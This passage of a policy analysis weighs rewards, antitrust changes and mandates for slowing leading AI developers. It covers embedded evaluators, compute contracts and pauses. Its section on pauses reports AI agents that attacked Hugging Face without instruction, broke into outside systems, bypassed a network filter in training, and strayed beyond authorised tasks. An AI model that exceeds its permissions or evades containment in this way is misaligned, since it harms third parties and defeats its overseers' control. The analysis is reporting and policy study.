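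Antitrust protection avoids some of these problems because it can reward the delay itself. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers an agreement among leading developers to stop work on a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability, and to resume once they have adequate safeguards. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict output, a classic violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection by limiting damages and making courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover the pause.

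Felstead wants Congress to extend the statute to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. Only the government can give developers this protection, and it is worth most to those whose delay costs depend on what their rivals do. If the leader's rivals also wait, the leader loses some sales but keeps its place. In the example, the leader would break even if a joint pause cut its cost of delay from $1 billion to $100 million. That $100 million, plus $100 million for audits and staff, would equal its $200 million gain.

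This answers part of the objection to Olson's argument, because a joint pause removes much of the reason to fear losing position. But a developer that abandons the pause loses only legal protection for an agreement it no longer wants, so it faces almost no penalty for leaving. The protection would help leaders start a pause they already wanted, but something else would have to hold them to it when one of them was tempted to release early.

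It is also uncertain how often antitrust law is the real obstacle. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies from working together even when a court would have allowed it, and he notes that Anthropic has asked for clearer rules. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why they left out unreleased models. Commercial secrecy could explain it just as well, and changing the law would not remove that obstacle.

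### Redirecting the next dollar

Arbel argues that financial rewards can influence even rich developers. His main example is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies that already had plenty of money a tax credit for research into rare diseases. In Arbel's account, the credit changed where they spent additional money, and hundreds of drugs for neglected diseases won approval in the following decades. He expects a tax credit for safety research to affect AI companies' spending in the same way.

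Wealth matters less here because even a very rich company wants the better return. Suppose a leader can spend its next $100 million on a project to make its models more capable, which would earn back $115 million, or on a safety project, which would earn back $95 million. It chooses the first. A 25 percent credit raises the safety project's return to $120 million, so the leader chooses that instead. This is a weakness in the argument that leaders don't respond to rewards, which relies on comparing the whole reward with the whole cost of a standard. Arbel's credit only has to change one decision at a time.

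The drug comparison makes the tax credit look somewhat more effective than it was. The same Act gave companies seven years of exclusive sales for an approved orphan drug, so the credit can't account for everything that followed. A drug company also ends up with something to sell, while much safety research produces knowledge that competitors can use for free. A larger credit might be necessary to compensate. Arbel's partial solution is to let companies patent safety techniques, provided they license them to others on fair terms.

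He also concedes that it is hard to tell safety research from ordinary work on better models. Scores on safety tests often correlate with general capability, so a developer could claim the credit for research it would have done anyway. Arbel doubts that developers would go to great lengths to do this, given the modest sums and the risk to their reputations. But describing an existing project as safety research takes little effort, and a developer with a large research budget has many projects that would fit.

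A more serious problem is that Arbel's measures aren't meant to slow anyone down. He recommends tax credits and procurement incentives partly because they "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". That makes them easier to pass into law, but restraint means giving up or delaying a profitable step. A developer could claim the research credit every year without delaying any release. In the example above, the leader moves $100 million away from capability research, which is a kind of restraint if it has only $100 million left to spend. A leader that can raise more money will probably do both projects.

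Arbel's credit for customers fits the worked example better. Businesses and individuals would get a tax reduction worth perhaps 10 percent of what they spent on AI services that met a safety certification. If all of the leader's $60 billion in sales qualified, its customers would receive $6 billion a year. The leader could cover its $900 million shortfall by capturing only 15 percent of that through higher prices or extra sales. The newcomer's customers would receive at most $10 million. A reward that rises in proportion to sales therefore suits leaders much better than the original certificate, and the government could withdraw it from any developer that broke the standard.

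The credit would also become harder to refuse as more developers qualified, because a leader without the certificate would be selling a more expensive product than its certified rivals. But the government would spend $6 billion a year on the leader's customers to obtain a month's delay that the leader values at $1 billion, and it would also pay for the customers of other certified firms.

His "AI Safety Charter" would offer firms that lead on safety smaller benefits, including priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He would also award a presidential medal to perhaps three organisations a year. He thinks companies compete for status as well as money, and that smaller labs copy what leading labs are proud of. A medal that so few organisations can win seems more likely to attract the leaders than the newcomers. But like the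 research credit, it would reward them for discoveries, not necessarily for waiting.

### What business customers will pay for

A tax credit may be unnecessary if customers already pay more for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models an AI developer whose customers are several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The businesses bear the cost if the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

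Suppose the developer sells subscriptions, and the businesses still do some of their own safety training. The developer's chosen amount of training, *n*, is then

$$n = \left(\frac{m\,\phi\,\rho\,\lambda}{\lambda_p}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

where *m* is the number of businesses, *φ* is the share of the gains from each deal that the developer wins in negotiation, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well its training carries over to each business's own task. A unit of safety training costs a business *λ* and the developer *λ<sub>p</sub>*. If *ρ* is one-half, a developer with twice as many business customers does four times as much safety training, because a single improvement to the model benefits all of them. If more customers are a sign of a leading developer, the result suggests that leaders have the strongest commercial reason to invest.

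The developer still does less training than would maximise the total profit of the developer and its customers. The formula for that amount is the same but without *φ*. If the developer gets half the gains from each deal and *ρ* is again one-half, it does only a quarter of that amount. A subsidy could close the gap, which supports Arbel's proposal. But as long as the customers do some of their own training, they cut it back when the developer does more, and the final product is no safer. A subsidy to the developer makes the product safer only when the developer already does all the training, which is more likely when it has many customers.

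That is a reason to direct subsidies at large developers, but the model doesn't compare large developers with small ones. Its main version has a single developer and assumes that the business customers are identical. In an extension with several developers, competition lowers their fees but not their safety investment. The extension doesn't cover whether a leader would invest more than a newcomer.

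Safety in the model also costs a developer much less than restraint would. It means extra training against problems such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which costs money but never makes the AI less useful or delays its release. A travel agency may well pay more for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it might not pay the developer to hold back a more capable one for a month.

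## The case that rewards are the wrong tool for restraining leading developers

Some critics would drop rewards for leading developers altogether. One group thinks safety standards protect the leaders from competition, and that rewarding firms for meeting them makes this worse. Another thinks rewards are too weak, and would instead bind the leaders by law or by agreements with one another. The two groups may struggle to agree on an alternative, because people who worry about competition are often just as suspicious of new laws.

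### How a safety standard can keep competitors out

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a change that makes its own business more expensive. The change has to hurt its competitors more. If they raise their prices to cover the new costs, the company can raise its prices too. Let *q* be the number of units it sells, Δ*P* the extra amount it can charge for each without losing sales, and Δ*AC* the increase in its average cost. It comes out ahead if

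$$q\,(\Delta P - \Delta AC) > 0$$

This works even if the company's competitors stay in business, as long as their prices stay high, so the company doesn't have to lose money until they go bankrupt, as it would in a price war.

In the invented example, audits and staff cost the leader $100 million, or about 0.17 percent of its revenue, and cost the newcomer $5 million, or 5 percent. If the standard raises prices across the market by 1 percent and nobody loses customers, the leader gains $600 million in revenue and ends up $500 million ahead, while the newcomer gains $1 million and ends up $4 million behind.

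This works only if the newcomer's prices limit what the leader can charge, and a firm with $100 million in sales probably has little effect on one with $60 billion. The leader's prices depend much more on other leaders, which would pay about as much as it does for audits. The theory fits better if many smaller developers together hold a substantial share of the market, or if some of them give capable models away. According to the newsletter AI Central, developers of freely downloadable models and mid-sized competitors would pay the most if the White House accord of September 2026 became law, because the companies that signed it already have the safety teams and auditors it describes.

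A reward can have the same effect as a mandate if buyers start to treat it as a requirement. In the original example, the newcomer gained $15 million from its certificate, which cost it $8 million, including the cost of delay. Suppose instead that it already had those contracts and prices, and that insurers, cloud companies and public buyers begin to refuse anyone without a certificate. The newcomer still complies, since it would otherwise lose $15 million, but it is $8 million worse off than before the scheme existed. Judged by the number of certificates, the scheme would look equally successful in both cases.

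Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has made a version of this criticism. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion on 15 September 2026 and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome too.

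Ferguson objected to regulation combined with an exemption, and he wasn't discussing tax credits or insurance discounts. His objection applies most directly to Felstead's proposal to legally protect joint pauses, which would let the leaders agree to release less. A month earlier, Ferguson had said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If he is right, a fixed audit fee will make up a growing share of the cost of entering the market.

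### Exempting smaller firms

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, Amodei thinks laws should spare firms unlikely to build frontier models, and he cites two state laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The newcomer in the example has a fifth of that revenue, so neither law would apply to it.

Lawfare adds that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them. They may be right, because a large customer can write the legal standard into its contracts with every supplier, and a growing start-up has to prepare before it reaches the threshold.

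An exemption for small firms also works much better with a mandate than with a reward. A legislature can leave them out of a law. But if a provider gives them the reward without requiring them to meet the standard, the reward is no longer selective, and if it leaves them out of the scheme, they lose the benefit and may look unsafe beside certified competitors. A cheaper certificate with fewer conditions might help if customers accepted it. Someone who worries mainly about the burden on newcomers therefore has a reason to prefer a law for the leaders over a reward open to everyone.

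### Laws written for large developers

Three laws already put heavier duties on the developers of the most advanced models. They define those developers by revenue, by the number of calculations used to train a model, or by both.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
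| New York's RAISE Act | At least $500 million in revenue | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure them, report incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

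The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic also supported SB 315 in Illinois, a transparency bill like the California and New York measures.

A company such as Safe Superintelligence could train a very dangerous model and still avoid SB 53's heaviest duties because its revenue is below the law's threshold. The European threshold would cover it, but can also cover companies with far less money than the leaders.

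None of these laws sets a minimum delay, and the American fines would be too small to enforce one. If delay costs the leader $1 billion a month, a $1 million fine equals the cost of about 43 minutes. The European maximum is a stronger deterrent at 3 percent of revenue, or $1.8 billion for the leader. Suppose regulators told the leader to spend a month on extra testing, at a cost of $1.1 billion. It would comply if it thought the chance of the full fine was above 61 percent. If a rival's launch raised the cost of delay to $3 billion, the leader would do better to release the model and pay the fine.

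A fine has the same weakness as a reward, since either can be too small when the temptation is greatest. The leader can't pay to ignore an order that blocks the release, if the authorities enforce it. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market. Amodei called in 2026 for a US agency with similar power, and The Decoder reports that he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before airlines can fly them.

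### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want training to stop.

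His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

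Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In the two-company model, evaluators could raise *p*, each company's confidence that the other is taking care.

Agreements among the leaders are an older idea. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities. The first and mildest relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree to pause together. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. The fourth legally requires testing and pausing. Amodei's second step resembles the second and third versions. The cartel model gives some reason to think these could work, at least if the companies are of similar strength.

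Leading developers disagree about whether they need a waiver from antitrust law. Amodei wanted a narrow one for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express. But talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing to delay model releases.

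Amodei thinks leaders respond to one kind of reward, the ability to attract talented researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. Talented researchers are hard to replace even for a company with plenty of money, so this reward may avoid the problem of outside options. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that what recruits say is always honest, since people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values.

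### What happened to the evaluator pledges

Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is an awkward choice because the two companies already had a joint business group and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

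The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, looks stronger. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's team began receiving employee-like access in October. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

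OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match the commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access only to agreed areas, to find out whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

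This access is useful but well short of an employee's. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

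In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

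The narrower programme came about nine weeks after Altman's promise. The promise carried no reward or penalty, so OpenAI lost little except some goodwill by offering less. That is one reason to write the requirement into law, as Amodei now proposes. Even full access wouldn't restrain a company directly, though, because evaluators can publish their findings but can't stop a release.

### From pledges to legislation

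By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law for frontier companies only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five parts. The first is a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except in safety work. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety.

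Amodei doesn't want compliance to protect a company in court. His position conflicts with the liability shields in the early drafts of California's SB 813, even though a shield is one of the few rewards large enough to influence the hypothetical leading developer.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, is more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. They would first define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI faster. This is closer to Arbel's idea of redirecting the next dollar than to Amodei's waiting period, so even some advocates of pacing see a role for incentives.

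Their 23 recommendations are mostly about preparation, including building government expertise, developing technology to verify agreements, and extending the US lead over China. They don't want any policy to disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. They would let companies share general scientific information voluntarily, but they want Congress to require disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated research. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements would cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, whereas the conditions of an insurance discount or a public contract may not.

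### Pauses without a reward

Leading developers sometimes hold back without a law or a reward, which complicates the case for mandates. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September 2026.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the company later paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

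Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured security tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent bypassed a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. It set no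 end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These companies stopped work for weeks with no certificate on offer, whereas the leader in the invented example would wait only about three days for one. However, a pause in training doesn't necessarily delay new products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, so the August pause may have cost it little in sales. Shelving GPT-6.1 is better evidence of restraint because it meant giving up a planned release.

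Fear of liability or regulation could explain much of this. A company that kept training as usual after its agents had attacked someone would struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. The FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating AI companies, and AI Central says the inquiry had been under way for weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The companies also had a business reason to stop, since an agent that escapes its limits can damage its developer's own systems. Conscience may have mattered as well, but we can't tell how much from a pause that came right after an embarrassing incident.

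Anthropic's next delay is a slightly better test, because the company held back without a selective reward while a rival moved ahead. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

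Even so, Anthropic may have gained from the delay. The company had recently gone public, and its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors punished the delay. The delay also made Anthropic's campaign for legislation more credible, and legislation might slow its rivals.

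The delay also doesn't commit Anthropic to do the same next time. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic had already weakened an earlier pledge to pause. It now keeps new frontier models out of research on their successors for 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. A company would presumably accept a longer delay if it expected everyone else to wait.

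### What could go wrong with mandates

A law that covers only leading developers spares newcomers the cost of audits, but the leaders may still shape it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but points out that the person proposing the rules runs the company currently winning the race. A slower race would suit whoever is ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to switch off a model. Revenue thresholds resolve neither problem, because a successful newcomer will eventually cross them and face tests designed around its larger competitors.

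Mandates are also slow. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, more than a year before it takes effect. Amodei concedes that AI is moving faster than legislation and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Once a law is in force, a company can follow its wording without serving its purpose. Mowshowitz thinks a developer could easily game a required risk report, and complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 but uses a different one in practice. Regulators who can only ask for documents may not notice the difference, which is another argument for evaluators inside the company.

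Other critics think Amodei's law would do too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such systems first.

The same worry applies to Amodei's own proposal. He says the leading US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a 90-day wait that stopped all progress would use up half of a six-month lead. The actual loss would probably be much smaller, because a developer could still sell the new model and use older ones for research, but the wait would apply again to each major new model. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data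 centres, so that the lead shrinks more slowly.

An agreement with China would address the problem directly, but neither government welcomed his first essay. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

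## Whether leading developers control their compute and can choose their partners

A company that supplies computing power could create a selective incentive by serving only developers that keep to a safety standard. The argument that such incentives bind leaders less depends on the assumption that a leading developer could do without this supplier, because it has its own machines or can easily find others. That fairly describes Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

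### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It divides total AI chip sales among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and evidence about large data centres. It counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

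Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, with an uncertainty interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. These figures are rough because a chip's speed on paper differs from the useful work it does, and because Epoch AI sometimes credits a company with chips that outside investors partly own.

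### Which leading developers rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
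| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Owned by its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly owned by its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly owned |

OpenAI's figure is better supported than most. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted into chips, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gave a similar total of 1.64 million. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Anthropic's figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity Anthropic had. OpenAI had a clear incentive to understate its rival's capacity, so Epoch allowed for a larger error. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide up their chips.

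Even with intervals this wide, a developer can clearly lead without owning much compute. OpenAI may have used more compute than Google DeepMind. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommendation systems, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft own enormous numbers of chips, but Epoch AI thinks their own labs are much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

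The premise therefore fits Google, Meta and SpaceXAI much better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic. In late 2025, even Meta began signing large deals to rent extra capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### Moves towards ownership

Anthropic has begun to take more control of its computing power. The prospectus for its share sale, published in October 2026, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, which is meant to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it. Anthropic will still be a tenant, although Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the programme as essentially setting up its own data centres. Anthropic's partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will own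 the data centres at one group of sites announced in August.

Other investors are buying the chips too. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting, describes a first batch of about 875,000 TPUs. An investment vehicle led by Apollo agreed to buy them and lease them to Anthropic for about $7.2 billion a year. After five years Anthropic can buy them for $95. It would then own the chips in the early 2030s, when newer ones will probably have overtaken them.

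Control of compute may matter more than legal ownership. An investor that has leased out chips on fixed terms mostly wants its rent, whereas a cloud company may want the machines for its own models when a contract ends. Anthropic Direct should therefore give Anthropic a better outside option even before it owns any hardware. But Anthropic would still depend on rivals such as Google, which helps develop the TPUs and guarantees the leases on the data centres that house them.

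OpenAI is moving in the same direction. Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* reports that OpenAI plans to start using chips of its own design and, according to one unnamed source, intends to buy chips from Google.

Money isn't the main obstacle for Anthropic, which said it would have $213 billion in cash and investments after its share sale. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, also thinks financing is unlikely to hold up the company's expansion in the near term. But construction takes time. Builders began levelling the ground for one Anthropic site in Louisiana in February 2026, and it will open in 2027 with about 245 megawatts. That is 7 percent of the 3.5 gigawatts Anthropic expected to have in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. A rich developer that lost a major supplier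 couldn't build replacement capacity before its next model was due.

### What the contracts allow

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms of Anthropic's largest contracts, including these five.

| Supplier | Amount | End date | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
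| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

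Long contracts usually bind the supplier as well as the customer, so Amazon probably couldn't impose a new safety condition before 2036 unless the contract already allowed it. Amazon would have more leverage when Anthropic asked for more capacity, which Anthropic does often. Anthropic aims to double its computing power in 2027.

SpaceX has more freedom to act because it can also end its agreement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If the leader in the invented example faced the same moving costs, it would wait about three to five months to avoid losing its supplier, but only three days to get the certificate.

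This threat is credible only if SpaceX can afford to carry it out. Once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX could probably find another customer while computing power is scarce, but a glut would leave it with idle machines. Even without a glut, its leverage may not last. According to an investor briefed on Goldman Sachs's forecasts, the bank expects Anthropic to start cutting back its SpaceX capacity in the second half of 2027.

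Anthropic has also made it easier to move its work between suppliers. It uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has software that sends each job to whichever suits it. According to Mint, one analyst told Business Insider that a customer able to do this negotiates very differently from one that can't. But switching is still difficult, especially for training, and another supplier must have spare capacity. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its computing power.

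### What the contracts do to the cost of waiting

The same contracts make a delay more expensive. Anthropic either can't cancel roughly 80 percent of its contractual obligations or must pay them whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. A company with bills this large can't easily give up months of sales, and it saves little on computing by waiting.

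A pause in training could be cheaper than a delayed release, though. In the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving customers, and at least 66 percent went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages all its capacity as a single pool, so if it stopped a training run while customers were waiting for capacity, it could use some of the freed machines to serve them. The extra sales would cover part of what it lost by pausing. This wouldn't help if those customers had already left for a rival's better model.

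### Suppliers that own shares or compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, but their shares give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Anthropic's founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

The investments probably make these suppliers less willing to enforce a safety standard. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, Amazon would lose rent and reduce the value of its stake. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic money at milestones in the delivery of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which ties the financing to expansion.

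A cloud company may have more influence over a developer by selling its models than by owning its shares. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud providers, which sell access to its models. A provider could stop offering a model that failed a safety standard, even if its contract required it to keep supplying the developer with chips. But the provider would lose its share of the sales, and some of its customers might move to a competitor that still offered the model.

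Suppliers that compete with the developers they rent to have a different motive. SpaceX, which builds its own Grok models, rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's and could learn things about its business that would help them compete.

Rivals with this kind of control could bind a leader to an agreement much more tightly than the earlier cartel example suggested. Suppose the largest firm in that example rents half of its capacity from its two smaller rivals, who take it back after it cheats. The rivals can then serve 80 of the 100 customers together instead of 40, which leaves the largest firm with 20 instead of 60. Cheating still gains it about $13 once, but now costs it about $47 in every later period. The firm will therefore keep to the agreement even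 if it values the next period's profit at only 22 percent of this period's, compared with the two-thirds required in the original example.

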